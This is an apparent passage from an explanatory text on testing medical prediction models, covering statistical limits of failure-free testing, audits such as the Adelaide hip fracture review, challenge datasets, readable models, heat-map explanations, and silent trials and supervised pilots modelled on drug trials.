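### What a test without failures proves

Even if nobody can list every failure mode, a test can limit how often failures of any kind occur. Suppose the true failure rate is $p$ and a tester examines $n$ independent cases. The chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. To be 95% confident, the tester rules out any rate that would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The rates that remain satisfy

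$$(1-p)^n \ge 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. After 3,000 cases without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This holds whatever the causes of failure, including ones nobody has thought of. However, the cases must be a random sample of those people will use the model on, and the tester must be able to recognise a failure. The calculation is most useful for rare and serious failures, since few models would get through 3,000 cases without any mistake.

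The limit applies to the average failure rate across all patients. If a group makes up 1% of patients, a random sample of 3,000 contains about 30 of them, and 30 clean cases only show that the group's failure rate is below about 10%. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs 3,000 clean cases from the group, which means sampling about 300,000 patients. The tester can select 3,000 members directly only if the records identify the group, which they don't for a hidden subgroup.

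Making the claim for many groups at once takes even more data. To be 95% confident about all 9,120 groups defined by three attributes, a tester would replace the 3 in the formula with about 12 (using the Bonferroni correction), so each group would need about 12,000 clean cases.

Engineers found a similar limit for software that controls aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a requirement of at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this requirement would fail about once in ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. The international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that very high reliability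 is hard to demonstrate this way, according to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) calculates how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they are as safe as human drivers. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. This would take 100 cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating a death rate of that size to within 20% would require 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same cars. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so a few million miles without an injury would have been enough to show that the injury rate was no higher than for human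 drivers.

Hospital models rarely have to meet such strict standards, and a computer can run thousands of cases in minutes. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handled one input a day and each test took a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years would shrink to 1.3 years. But they noted that testers must also check whether each answer was right, which often takes longer than producing it. For a model that predicts death within five years, testers must wait five years or rely on old records. The number of patients with known outcomes usually limits testing more than computing time does.

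### Estimating what remains unseen

When a test does produce errors, they provide a clue to how many kinds are still missing from the list. Suppose reviewers examine 60 errors and sort them into types, and nine of the types occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next error will be of a new type:

$$\frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{errors reviewed}} = \frac{9}{60} = 15\%$$

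This works because one of the 60 errors, removed at random, can be treated as the next one to arrive. Its type is absent from the other 59 only if that type occurred once, and the chance of picking such an error is nine in 60. If the 60 errors came from 1,200 patients, unseen types of error would affect about 0.75% of patients, or one in 133.

The estimate assumes that the reviewed errors are a random sample of the errors that will occur in use. Errors from one hospital may reveal little about those at another, and several errors from the same patient should not count as independent observations. The estimate also assumes that reviewers notice the errors. They would not have found the asthma pattern this way, because the model's predictions of low risk agreed with the recorded outcomes.

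The estimate also assumes that errors can be sensibly sorted into types. If the reviewers count missed fractures of the hip, wrist and ankle as one type instead of three, they may have fewer types that occur only once, and the estimate would then drop without any change to the model. They should therefore decide on the categories before counting. With only nine types that occurred once, the estimate is rough, and a true figure of 8% or 22% would not be surprising. It also applies only to the next few errors, because each new type the reviewers add to their list leaves fewer to discover.

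The estimate does not measure how serious the unseen errors are. The 15% could be one fairly common type that the sample happened to miss or a hundred rare ones, and any of them could be fatal.

### Why the search is still worthwhile

Searching for failures is useful even though no search can find them all. A search can remove most of the harm even if it finds only a small fraction of the failure modes, because common failures tend to turn up first. Butler and Finelli give data from an experiment in which programmers repeatedly tested a program and removed the bugs they found. The first version in their table failed on 98% of inputs. After the programmers removed five bugs, the program failed on 0.08%.

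Butler and Finelli extrapolated the trend in the same data to see how long the program would take to reach the standard for aircraft. The programmers would have had to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one alone would have taken about 340,000 years. Testing had made the program much safer, but more testing of the same kind could not prove it safe enough to fly a plane.

Underspecification can make a search more useful. If ten versions of a model score equally well on the standard test but one does better on images from an unfamiliar camera, the developer can choose that one without losing accuracy on the standard test. This may be better than averaging the ten, since D'Amour and colleagues found that on heavily pixelated photographs the average of 50 networks never did as well as the best single one. But because the developer used that camera's images to choose the version, estimating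 fairly how it will perform on new equipment requires images from another camera.

Repairing a predictive model is also less predictable than removing a bug from a program. Retraining a model to fix one failure may introduce others. The 3,000 clean cases that the old version passed are not evidence for the new one, so the developer has to run them again. If the developer used any of those cases in the repair, the new version needs fresh ones.

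## Searching for failures nobody has listed

Some failures are found only when a person looks at the cases, as with the missing chest drains and the X-rays stored with black and white reversed. An audit makes this inspection systematic, so finding failures depends less on luck.

Liu and colleagues describe a five-step audit that they adapted from Raji and colleagues' general procedure for AI systems. Developers can run it before release, and hospitals can run it on models they have bought but cannot change.

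### The five steps of an audit

The audit begins with scoping, in which the auditors write down the model's intended use and benefits. Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that detects hip fractures in emergency patients. Its intended use covers both detection and the care that follows, which is admission under the orthopaedic team and further scans where necessary. The intended benefits include faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. The auditors also name any outcome so serious that it should never happen, comparable to operating on the wrong limb in ordinary surgery. If a hospital plans to use the model for something the developer did not describe, the auditors know to look for errors there.

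In the next step, mapping, the auditors follow a case through the clinic. They record who takes the image, what happens to it before the model receives it, who sees the output, and which existing checks would catch a mistake. They list what could go wrong at each point and rank the risks. Mapping requires people who know the wards as well as people who know the model.

The auditors then collect a description of the data, a diagram of how cases reach the model (including which ones are discarded on the way), the results of earlier tests and, if possible, the model itself. Liu and colleagues give the full training data a low priority, because a neural network can make almost no errors on its training cases and still do badly in use. A written description of the training data is easier to get and often more useful, since it shows which kinds of patients were rare. Companies seldom hand over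 a model's code, but Liu and colleagues think auditors get most of the same benefit by submitting new cases and seeing the outputs. That is enough to review errors and test subgroups, but not to run Brown and colleagues' shortcut test, which requires retraining the model many times.

Testing has three parts. In exploratory error analysis, the auditors compare every false alarm and missed case with some correctly handled cases to find what the errors have in common. In subgroup testing, they measure performance in recorded groups, such as men and women, and in any groups that the risk list or the errors suggest. The suggested groups are often hidden subgroups, so someone has to label the cases first. In adversarial testing, the auditors alter the input to see what the model does, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers on chest X-rays.

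The audit ends with reflection, in which the auditors compare the results with the model's intended use and decide what to do. A developer can retrain the model or change its threshold. A hospital can have a person check the output, restrict the model's use or stop using it. Liu and colleagues want auditors to report errors even when a doctor caught them in time, because another hospital may not have the same check.

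### Scoring the risks

The ranking in the mapping step comes from failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), which medicine adopted from engineering. Kobo-Greenhut, Sharlin and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic prediction of failure modes in healthcare*, call it the most widely used method in healthcare for analysing hazards in advance. A team from several professions brainstorms how each part of a process could fail, then scores each failure.

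In the hip fracture audit, severity ran from 1 (no injury and no need to intervene) to 4 (possible injury or death, and an extreme loss of trust). Frequency ran from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The ranking below uses these scales, but the failures and their scores are invented. Each risk score is severity times frequency.

| Failure | Severity | Frequency | Risk score |
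|---|---|---|---|
| Model misses a fracture and the patient goes home | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| False alarm leads to an unnecessary scan | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Another patient's image reaches the model | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Result arrives after the doctor has decided | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The team would start with the missed fractures and the false alarms. These have tied scores, even though a missed fracture can kill a patient and a false alarm wastes a scan. The scores also compress large differences. A failure that happens several times a day is hundreds of times as frequent as one that happens once in six months, but its frequency score is only four times as high.

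Liu and colleagues therefore warn that the score does not measure safety, and that nobody should set a cut-off below which a risk counts as acceptable. The score ranks the risks so that auditors know what to test first, and it gives the next audit a baseline.

Some hospital scales, such as the one in *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, a study of dispensing at a teaching hospital in Sri Lanka, add a score for how hard a failure is to detect. In the invented ranking, a detection score would break the tie, because a false alarm is visible on the scan, while a missed fracture may go unnoticed until the patient comes back. The hip fracture auditors left detection out. Most of the failures on their list would have been hard to detect, so nearly all would have had the same score.

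FMEA takes a lot of staff time (Kobo-Greenhut et al.), and its results can be hard to reproduce (Liu et al.). It also covers only the failures the team thought of. To find the others, auditors have to look at what the model got wrong.

### The hip fracture audit

*Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design* (Oakden-Rayner, 2021) reports the audit that Liu and colleagues use as their example. The audit examined the Adelaide model that kept its AUC of 0.99 when Badgeley and colleagues matched its test cases. Different steps of the evaluation produced different findings.

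| Step | Cases | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison with doctors | 400 hips, Adelaide | AUC 0.994, against 0.969 for five radiologists |
| External validation | 81 hips, Stanford | AUC 0.98, but sensitivity of 75.0% instead of 95.5% |
| Planned subgroup tests | The same 400 hips | No clear weakness |
| Review of errors | The ten errors among the 400 | Half of the hips with abnormal bones were errors |

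The comparison with doctors put the radiologists at some disadvantage. They knew only that the patients were emergency cases who needed a pelvic X-ray, and an answer counted as finding a fracture only if it was definite, so "likely fracture, needs further imaging" counted as a miss. This suited the study's purpose of testing whether the model could spare patients further scans, but it isn't how radiologists normally work. Even so, an AUC of 0.994 leaves little doubt that the model was good at ranking hips from Adelaide by likelihood of fracture.

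At Stanford, the AUC hardly changed, so a report that gave only the AUC would have made the external validation look successful. But sensitivity fell at the threshold the researchers had chosen. They had set it at 0.62 on the development data, to match the best sensitivity that any doctor achieved. At that threshold, the model missed nine of 200 fractures in Adelaide and ten of 40 at Stanford. With only 40 fractures, the 95% confidence interval for the sensitivity at Stanford is wide, from about 59% to 87%, but even the top of that range is well below the sensitivity in Adelaide. Oakden-Rayner concluded that the drop would make the model unusable at Stanford without a new threshold.

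To get the sensitivity back above 95%, the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001. The model then raised false alarms on about 12% of the healthy hips. That estimate is probably optimistic, because they chose the new threshold using the same 81 images they tested it on.

A model's sensitivity at a given threshold can change at a new hospital even if its AUC doesn't, because the scores can all fall without affecting the AUC, as with the ADNEX estimates divided by 100. Oakden-Rayner thought that a model which keeps its AUC should also have fairly stable sensitivity, and had no explanation for the shift. Why the scores fell so far remains unexplained.

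The planned subgroup tests covered sex, age, and the location and severity of the fracture. The model did better than the radiologists in every group except subtle fractures, and there were only nine of those. If the auditors had stopped there, they would have found nothing wrong with the model in Adelaide except an ordinary error rate.

Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, then looked at the ten errors one at a time and found that several of the hips had unusual bones. Nobody had labelled the images for this, so Oakden-Rayner went back through all 400 and found six with either Paget's disease (which disturbs the internal structure of bone) or a severely deformed femoral head. The model was wrong on three of the six, an error rate of 50%, compared with 2.5% overall.

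Six cases are too few to establish a rate. The confidence interval runs from about 12% to 88%, and the group was also noticed because it contained errors. Oakden-Rayner accepts that such findings are not statistically reliable and says they are meant to uncover possible problems. This one is a good lead, since finding it took one radiologist and ten images, and none of the planned groups pointed to it.

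Another of the ten errors was a fracture with the bone visibly out of place, which a doctor would be unlikely to miss. No other case resembled it, so there was no pattern to investigate. The audit also could not check for some failures. For instance, the researchers had no data on ethnicity for their own patients, so they could not test for differences between ethnic groups.

### A test set of hard cases

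Reviewing errors works only if the test set contains the cases on which the model fails. A random sample of 400 hips happened to include six with abnormal bones, and might easily have included none. A hospital can instead collect difficult cases on purpose.

Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues tried this at a group of community hospitals in Mississauga, Ontario (*The Challenge Dataset*, 2022). The hospitals were considering a commercial model that flags abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists can read those first. The researchers decided what the model was for, chose several kinds of difficult case, and calculated how many of each they needed. They then collected and labelled the cases, ran the model on them, and had a radiologist review its mistakes.

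The number of cases a hospital needs depends on how large a drop in performance it is willing to miss. If a model's true sensitivity is 95%, the hospital needs 19 abnormal images to have an 80% chance of showing that sensitivity is above 70%. It needs 68 to show that sensitivity is above 85%, and 203 to show that it is above 90%, with the same chance of success. Sanayei and colleagues accepted the lower limits for rare kinds of case because images of them are hard to find.

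They ended up with 410 images. The developer had reported a sensitivity of about 96%.

| Images | Number | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Random recent X-rays | 250 | 75.2% |
| Critical findings | 40 | 52.5% |
| Unusual findings | 20 | 50% |
| A single finding and nothing else | 20 | 50% |

(The other 80 images were poor-quality X-rays and collapsed lungs with and without chest tubes.)

The 50% figures are rough, with confidence intervals of about 27% to 73%. But three other models, which the researchers trained on public datasets, also did much worse on the difficult cases than they had in their reported results. All four models missed an obvious case of air in the centre of the chest, which can be a surgical emergency.

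The drop on the random X-rays is harder to interpret because the commercial model was built to detect ten kinds of problem in the lungs, their lining and the centre of the chest, while the hospital wanted to know about any abnormality. In one of the reviewed cases, sickle cell disease had altered the patient's bones, and most such models are not trained to detect bone problems. Some of the misses were therefore probably abnormalities that the model was not designed to find. That would make the model no safer for sorting patients at that hospital, but retraining may not be the remedy. The hospital would have chosen a model that did not match its needs, which the scoping step of an audit should reveal.

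The 410 images amounted to only about 1% of the X-rays taken at the site in a year. Sanayei and colleagues estimated that if radiologists flagged suitable cases during their normal work, they would have over 80% of the set in six months and 96% in a year, though the last few rare cases could require three years of records. They suggest that other hospitals can also expect to collect about 1% of their X-rays each year, but they have not tested this elsewhere. At that rate, a hospital that takes 4,000 X-rays a year would need ten years to collect 400 cases. It needs as many difficult cases as a large hospital does, so it would have to search its old records or share a set with neighbouring hospitals.

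Someone also has to choose which kinds of case go into a challenge set, and Sanayei and colleagues say that no list of them can be comprehensive. A challenge set is best at finding unexpected failures on cases people already expect to be difficult. Such a set would have included the abnormal hips in Adelaide only if a radiologist had thought of Paget's disease beforehand.

### Models that people can read

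To find a pattern like the asthma problem in the pneumonia models, someone has to look at the model itself. Those models' predictions agreed with the records, so no review of errors would have exposed the problem.

Caruana and colleagues returned to 14,199 of the pneumonia patients in 2015 with a type of model that is more flexible than logistic regression but still readable. It calculates the risk $p$ from

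$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$$

In logistic regression, each feature's contribution is a straight line. Here, each $f_j$ can be a curve of almost any shape, which the program learns from the data. The terms $f_{ij}$ allow two features to act together, as when cancer raises the risk more for young patients than for old ones. Each of these terms can be viewed as a coloured grid. Because there are too many pairs to include them all, the program fits the single curves first, then ranks the pairs by how much they improve the result and keeps only the best. The pneumonia model had 46 single curves and ten of the 1,035 possible pairs.

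Reading such a model takes little mathematics, because each curve gives a score for the patient's value and the model adds the scores. For an otherwise average patient with a 10% risk, being over 85 adds about 0.35 to the score, which raises the risk to about 14%. Being under 50 subtracts 0.25 and lowers the risk to 8%. A fever above 41.5°C adds at least 1 point, for a risk of 23% or more. Because each curve averages zero across the patients, an editor can delete one without making the model's predictions too high or too low overall.

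On the 4,352 test patients, the readable model was also the most accurate of those compared.

| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests (averages of many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (trees that correct one another's errors) | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single curves only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 |

The differences are small, and Caruana and colleagues don't make much of them. More importantly, making the model readable doesn't seem to have hurt its performance on this problem. The additive model achieved most of the improvement over logistic regression that the neural networks of the 1990s had shown.

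The asthma effect was visible as a score below zero for patients with asthma. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk of death. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients got care earlier or got more care, and they recommend investigating both effects and probably removing or correcting them. The earlier project also had readable models but had not noticed either effect, so readable models evidently help only to the extent that people read them.

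The curves also revealed problems with the records. The one for heart rate showed high risk at very low and very high rates, and the same risk everywhere from 40 to 120 beats per minute. The researchers checked and found no patients in that range. The hospitals had recorded normal heart rates as zero, the same as missing ones, and 91% of patients had a zero. Patients without a result for one blood test also had a lower risk, presumably because doctors did not order it for people who looked well. If a hospital later gave everybody the test, the model would lose that clue.

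### Thousands of curves and plausible stories

Fifty-six curves fit on a few pages, but the additive model in Caruana and colleagues' second study had 4,456 terms. It predicted which patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home, using 3,956 features and data from about 196,000 training patients. Its AUC of 0.783 was level with that of the best unreadable model. The researchers did not try to examine the whole model, and instead showed the six most important terms for each of three patients. At two minutes per term, a doctor would need about 150 hours to read all of it.

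They suggest sorting the terms by importance, and note that usually fewer than 100 are relevant to any one patient. A term that affects only a rare group has little influence on the AUC, so it would come near the bottom of a list sorted by that measure. It would rank higher by another of their measures, the largest effect a term can have on any patient. They recommend combining several measures.

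A reviewer who finds a strange curve still has to decide what it means. In the pneumonia model, risk jumped slightly at age 67 and again at 86. Caruana and colleagues wondered whether the first jump reflected retirement, which might change people's insurance and how quickly they see a doctor. They were less sure about the second, which might reflect doctors treating the very old differently or be an accident of the model. They proposed training on other samples to see whether the jump at 86 persisted. When they fitted smoother curves to the same data, some of the detail in the age curve disappeared, so what a reviewer sees depends partly on the method. Adding or removing a related feature can also change the curves.

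Explanations of this kind are easy to invent, and a less careful reviewer might stop at the first one. A reviewer satisfied that people with asthma seek help sooner, for example, might have accepted the low risk predicted for them. The explanation would have been partly correct, but the model would still have been dangerous for deciding whom to send home.

Images pose a more basic difficulty, because a doctor can interpret a curve for age or temperature but not one for the brightness of a single pixel. Networks that read X-rays therefore need a different approach.

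### Explanations added afterwards

Researchers usually leave the network as it is and use a second program to explain its output, a method called post hoc explanation. For images, the explanation is most often a heat map colouring the areas that most influenced the result.

In the hip fracture audit, the heat maps showed that the model tended to concentrate on the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck, where radiologists also look for a break in a smooth curve. The maps rarely highlighted the outer edge, even when the bone was clearly broken there. In the obvious fracture that the model missed, the displaced pieces of bone formed a fairly smooth inner curve, which the model may have taken for an intact hip. Oakden-Rayner calls this explanation speculative because it rests on a single error.

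Such readings of heat maps are risky. In an article that is also a chapter of the same thesis, Oakden-Rayner, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Andrew Beam discuss a heat map from a pneumonia model. Its brightest area contained both signs of disease and the border of the heart, and the map could not show which of these had influenced the model, or whether the model had responded to some texture left by the scanner. People tend to assume the explanation they hope for, so a doctor who sees colour over the diseased part of a lung will conclude that the model recognised the disease.

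The maps can also look convincing when a network has never been trained, as Adebayo and colleagues found in 2018 experiments that the article cites. Gu and Tresp altered images so that a network gave the wrong answer, and found that common kinds of heat map barely changed. The three researchers add that hardly anyone tests whether explanations are accurate, and cite evidence that explanations can make people worse at noticing a model's serious mistakes.

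They want developers and auditors to use the method on many cases at once, instead of doctors using it on one patient. Heat maps showed, for example, that a skin cancer model was focusing on surgeons' ink marks. When a pattern like this repeats, an auditor can test it, for instance by covering the ink and running the model again. The more recent method of Achara and colleagues also applies explanations to a whole collection of images.

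Ink is easy to spot on a heat map because it is in one place and anyone can recognise it. A cue spread over the whole image is harder to spot. Zech and colleagues found that most parts of an X-ray were enough to identify the hospital, so a network that relied on the hospital might produce a map with colour almost anywhere, including over the lungs. An auditor who did not already suspect the hospital would have little reason to question the map.

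Some faults would go unnoticed even with a perfect explanation of the model. Ghassemi and her co-authors point out that understanding every part of the cost model Obermeyer and colleagues examined would not have revealed its bias, because the bias came from the choice of prediction target.

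## Staged testing borrowed from clinical trials

An audit examines a model before doctors act on its output, so it can miss harms that arise only in use. Drug developers have a similar problem, because nobody can foresee everything a new molecule might do in the body, and laboratory and animal tests miss some of its effects. Clinical trials therefore limit how many people are exposed to an unknown harm before someone notices it.

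### How drug trials handle unforeseen harms

A new drug usually goes through four phases of testing in people. In phase I, researchers look for toxic effects and a suitable dose, and in phase II, for early evidence that the drug works. Phase III is a large trial of its benefits and harms, and phase IV is monitoring after approval. Suppose, for illustration, that 30, 300, 3,000 and 300,000 people take a drug in these phases. In each phase, the chance that at least one person suffers a given side effect depends on how common that effect is.

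| People taking the drug | Affects 1 in 10 | Affects 1 in 1,000 | Affects 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 96% | 3% | 0.03% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 26% | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 3% |
| 300,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 95% |

Staged testing can reveal side effects that nobody predicted. A side effect that affects one person in ten will almost certainly appear in phase I, where it harms about three people. If the drug had gone straight to 300,000 people, it would have harmed 30,000. A harm that affects one in 100,000 will probably appear only after approval, which is why surveillance continues.

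Trial staff log adverse events, meaning any harmful change in a participant's health during the trial, whether or not anyone expected it or blames the drug. They ask about particular symptoms and also record whatever participants mention unprompted. One heart attack among 3,000 participants proves little about the drug, because some would have had one anyway. Staff therefore keep the same log for a comparison group, and a difference between the groups can reveal a harm that nobody was looking for.

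Researchers also decide in advance what would make them stop the trial. Otherwise, people who have spent years on a drug could always find a reason to continue. (Large trials often have an independent data safety monitoring board to review the results as they come in.)

### Matching the stages to predictive models

*Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine* (Park, Jackson and colleagues, 2020) compared the phases of drug trials with the steps for evaluating medical AI. The researchers all worked for IBM, which was selling such products at the time. *From scanner to scalpel* (Saini, Jassar and colleagues, 2026) adapted IDEAL (Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study), a framework for new surgical techniques. Both papers are proposals, and neither tests whether hospitals that follow its stages harm fewer patients. Together they suggest roughly this sequence.

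| Stage for a model | Nearest drug stage | What it can reveal for the first time |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past records | Laboratory and animal tests | Overfitting and weakness in recorded groups |
| Silent trial | Phase I | Faults in live data, equipment and timing |
| Supervised pilot | Phase II | How doctors respond to the output |
| Randomised trial | Phase III | Whether patients do better |
| Monitoring | Phase IV | Rare harms and changes over time |

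A silent trial only loosely matches phase I, because phase I volunteers take the drug, while the model doesn't affect the care of patients in a silent trial. Park and colleagues don't list silent trials as a separate step, but they place the first evaluation on real-world data in phase I. Saini and colleagues put the silent trial at the end of the Development stage, before any live use.

Saini and colleagues deliberately set no number of patients for each stage. A new operation starts with a handful of patients and its record grows as surgeons perform it, but a model may have learned from millions of records without influencing a decision. The number of cases is therefore a poor measure of how far a model's testing has progressed. Saini and colleagues want developers to set the conditions for moving to the next stage or stopping before they start tuning the model.

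### Running a silent trial

In a silent trial, the model runs on new patients as they arrive, and researchers store its predictions without showing them to the doctors, who treat everyone as usual. The researchers later compare the predictions with what happened to the patients.

The model now gets its data from the hospital's live systems instead of a tidy archive, so laboratory results may arrive late or not at all. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation* (2026) recommends measuring these gaps and delays, along with calibration, subgroup performance and how often the model receives data from patients it was not built for. The cases are also new. *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (2025), which describes a silent trial of a lung cancer model, points out that the microscope slides did not exist when the developers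 finished the model. The slides therefore could not have influenced its training or the developers' choices.

The number of patients needed depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a sensitivity $p$ to within $d$ on either side, with 95% confidence, researchers need about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\, p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

ill patients. If they expect a sensitivity of 90% and want to know it to within five percentage points, that comes to 138. If one patient in ten is ill, the trial needs 1,380 patients, or about 14 weeks at a clinic that sees 20 suitable patients every working day.

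Finding out which patients were ill can take longer than running the model. In the silent phase of *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (2026), a system searched 884 clinical notes over three months for side effects of cancer immunotherapy. A research assistant read all the notes to establish the right answers, and an oncologist independently read the first 102. The two agreed closely, so the assistant's answers for the rest were probably reliable.

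When reading the notes doesn't provide the answer, researchers may need another laboratory test or the agreement of several experts. *High Time for Pathology AI* (2026) suggests both for cases where pathologists often disagree. For outcomes that take years, *AI as an intervention* (2025) suggests measuring an earlier outcome that is correlated with the one that matters. This makes the trial faster, but the earlier outcome, like any proxy label, may not reflect the one that matters, as happened when a health system used cost as a measure of illness.

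The model is hardest to evaluate on patients whom doctors never test. If it predicts illness and the doctor sends the patient home without a scan, the hospital's records cannot show whether the prediction was correct. Unless researchers follow up with these patients, they will mostly count illnesses that doctors already suspected.

### A model that flagged every kidney

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial in which Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children ran a model silently from August to December 2020. The model reads ultrasound images of infants with hydronephrosis, a swelling of the kidney caused by poor drainage. Most cases clear up without treatment, but some children need surgery. To tell them apart, doctors repeat the ultrasound every few months for years and sometimes order tests that involve catheters and radiation. The researchers hoped a model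 could use early images to identify the children who would need surgery.

The developers trained the model on past scans and held back a random 20% for testing. They set the threshold to aim for 90% sensitivity because missing an obstructed kidney would be especially harmful. Specificity in the table is the share of unobstructed kidneys that the model correctly left unflagged.

| Test | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
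|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back past scans | 0.90 | 92% | 69% |
| First silent trial | 0.50 | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with age and side of the body added | 0.51 | 100% | 0% |
| The same, with new images also saved as JPEG files | 0.85 | 98% | 32% |
| Second silent trial, after retraining | 0.91 | 97% | 54% |

In the first silent trial, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed. The team found two differences between the old and new patients. The new children were younger, at 35 weeks on average compared with 61, and a larger share of their obstructed kidneys were on the right. Both were reasonable explanations, but giving the model this information hardly helped.

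Performance dropped because the model was trained on JPEG files, while the new images were PNG files, some of which had not been processed the same way. Processing the new images the same way was not enough. Performance recovered only when the researchers also saved the results as JPEGs and reloaded them. Past records could not have revealed this fault, because they had all been through the conversion that was missing for the live images.

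If the hospital had gone straight to live use, doctors would soon have noticed a model that flagged everybody. A milder fault, such as a loss of ten percentage points of sensitivity, could have gone unnoticed for months. A silent trial of reasonable size has a good chance of catching that too.

The repaired model is less impressive than its AUC suggests. The AUC of 0.85 on the first silent dataset is probably slightly too high, because the researchers tried several repairs on that data, but the second trial used new scans and gave 0.91. However, specificity in that trial was 54%, so the model still flagged about 290 of 636 scans of unobstructed kidneys, a higher rate of false alarms than in the original test.

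The trial was also smaller than it looks. It included 136 scans of obstructed kidneys, close to the 138 in the calculation above, but they came from only 45 children. If each child contributes $m$ scans, and the model's successes on two scans of the same child have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ scans contain about as much information as

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With three scans per child and an invented correlation of 0.5, the 136 scans are worth 68, and the margin of error grows from five points to seven. Kwong and colleagues treated repeated scans as independent, so their confidence intervals are probably too narrow.

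Their subgroup results are weaker still. The second trial reports 100% sensitivity for girls, with an interval from 100% to 100%, but it included only six scans of obstructed kidneys in girls. A standard calculation gives an interval from 54% to 100%.

### What a silent trial cannot show

A silent trial measures how well a model predicts outcomes under existing treatment, because nobody acts on the output. It would not have exposed the error in the pneumonia models, since doctors would have kept sending asthmatics to intensive care.

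The Toronto model has a related weakness. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the child had surgery to relieve it, and they acknowledge that the decision to operate depends on the surgeon's judgement and the family's wishes. If surgeons operate on some children unnecessarily, the model is scored as correct when it predicts those operations. A silent trial also cannot show whether the model would spare children any invasive tests, because doctors don't see its output and so can't cancel a test in response.

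A 2026 review by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues in *Nature Health* found that silent trials varied widely in how they were run and what they measured. According to Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), some trials concentrated on statistics that were no use to doctors, and others reported the bare minimum, with no details of how the model performed in the clinic. There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. Melissa McCradden, who worked on both the review and the Toronto trial, wants silent trials to become mandatory.

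A model could easily pass a trial that reports only an AUC even if its threshold no longer works, as happened to the hip fracture model at Stanford. Requiring silent trials would therefore do limited good without some agreement on what they must report.

Evidence from the later stages is scarcer. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) searched four databases for studies of how clinical AI is evaluated and monitored after development, and included only 18. Some of these were silent evaluations or had no live component. The review excluded company and regulatory reports, so hospitals may be doing more monitoring than it found, but little of that work is available for others to learn from.

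### Recording harm in a supervised pilot

In a supervised pilot, a small number of doctors see the model's output and remain responsible for every decision. This is the first stage in which the model's output can harm someone, so it is also the first that needs a log of adverse events.

Suppose the invented pneumonia hospital runs a pilot with 500 patients, 50 of them with asthma, and the doctors follow the model and send all the asthmatics home. About ten asthmatics die, instead of two or three, along with about 45 of the other patients. If the log covers every death and lists each patient's other illnesses, anyone who reads it will find asthma in 18% of the 55 deaths, up from 5% before the pilot, even if they had not suspected asthma.

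Proper supervision should prevent such deaths. Most doctors would refuse to send home an asthmatic who was struggling to breathe, and a log of their refusals would show the same pattern before anyone died. Saini and colleagues want pilots to track how often doctors correct or override a model, and to include interviews with users.

A low override rate could mean that the model is right or that the doctors have stopped checking. Saini and colleagues suggest that, where feasible, doctors make their own assessment before they see the model's. Researchers can then count how often the model leads doctors to change a correct judgement to a wrong one, and how often it leads them to correct a wrong one.

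The log should also include harms to healthy people, because specificity measures how often false alarms occur but not their effects. *A “Do No Harm” Novel Safety Checklist and Research Approach* (Khan and Seto, 2023) cites studies of the Apple Watch's detection of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. False alarms made participants anxious and led to wrong diagnoses in young adults, who rarely have the condition.

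### A rule for pausing the pilot

A pilot also needs a stopping rule, which its organisers should write before the first patient enters. In this invented example, the hospital pauses the pilot if the model misses at least four of the first 20 ill patients. If the model misses each ill patient with probability $q$, the chance of a pause is

$$1 - \sum_{k=0}^{3} \binom{20}{k} q^k (1-q)^{20-k}$$

| Share of ill patients the model misses | Chance of a pause |
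|---|---|
| 5% | 2% |
| 10% | 13% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 30% | 89% |

The rule rarely interrupts a good model and usually catches a very bad one. The hospital can pause as soon as the fourth miss occurs, without waiting for all 20 patients. For a model that misses 30% of ill patients, the fourth miss comes on average at about the 13th ill patient.

Pausing after three misses instead of four would raise the chance of catching the bad model from 89% to 96%, but would pause the good one 8% of the time. That seems worth it when a missed illness can kill, since a pause only requires the hospital to spend some time looking into the misses.

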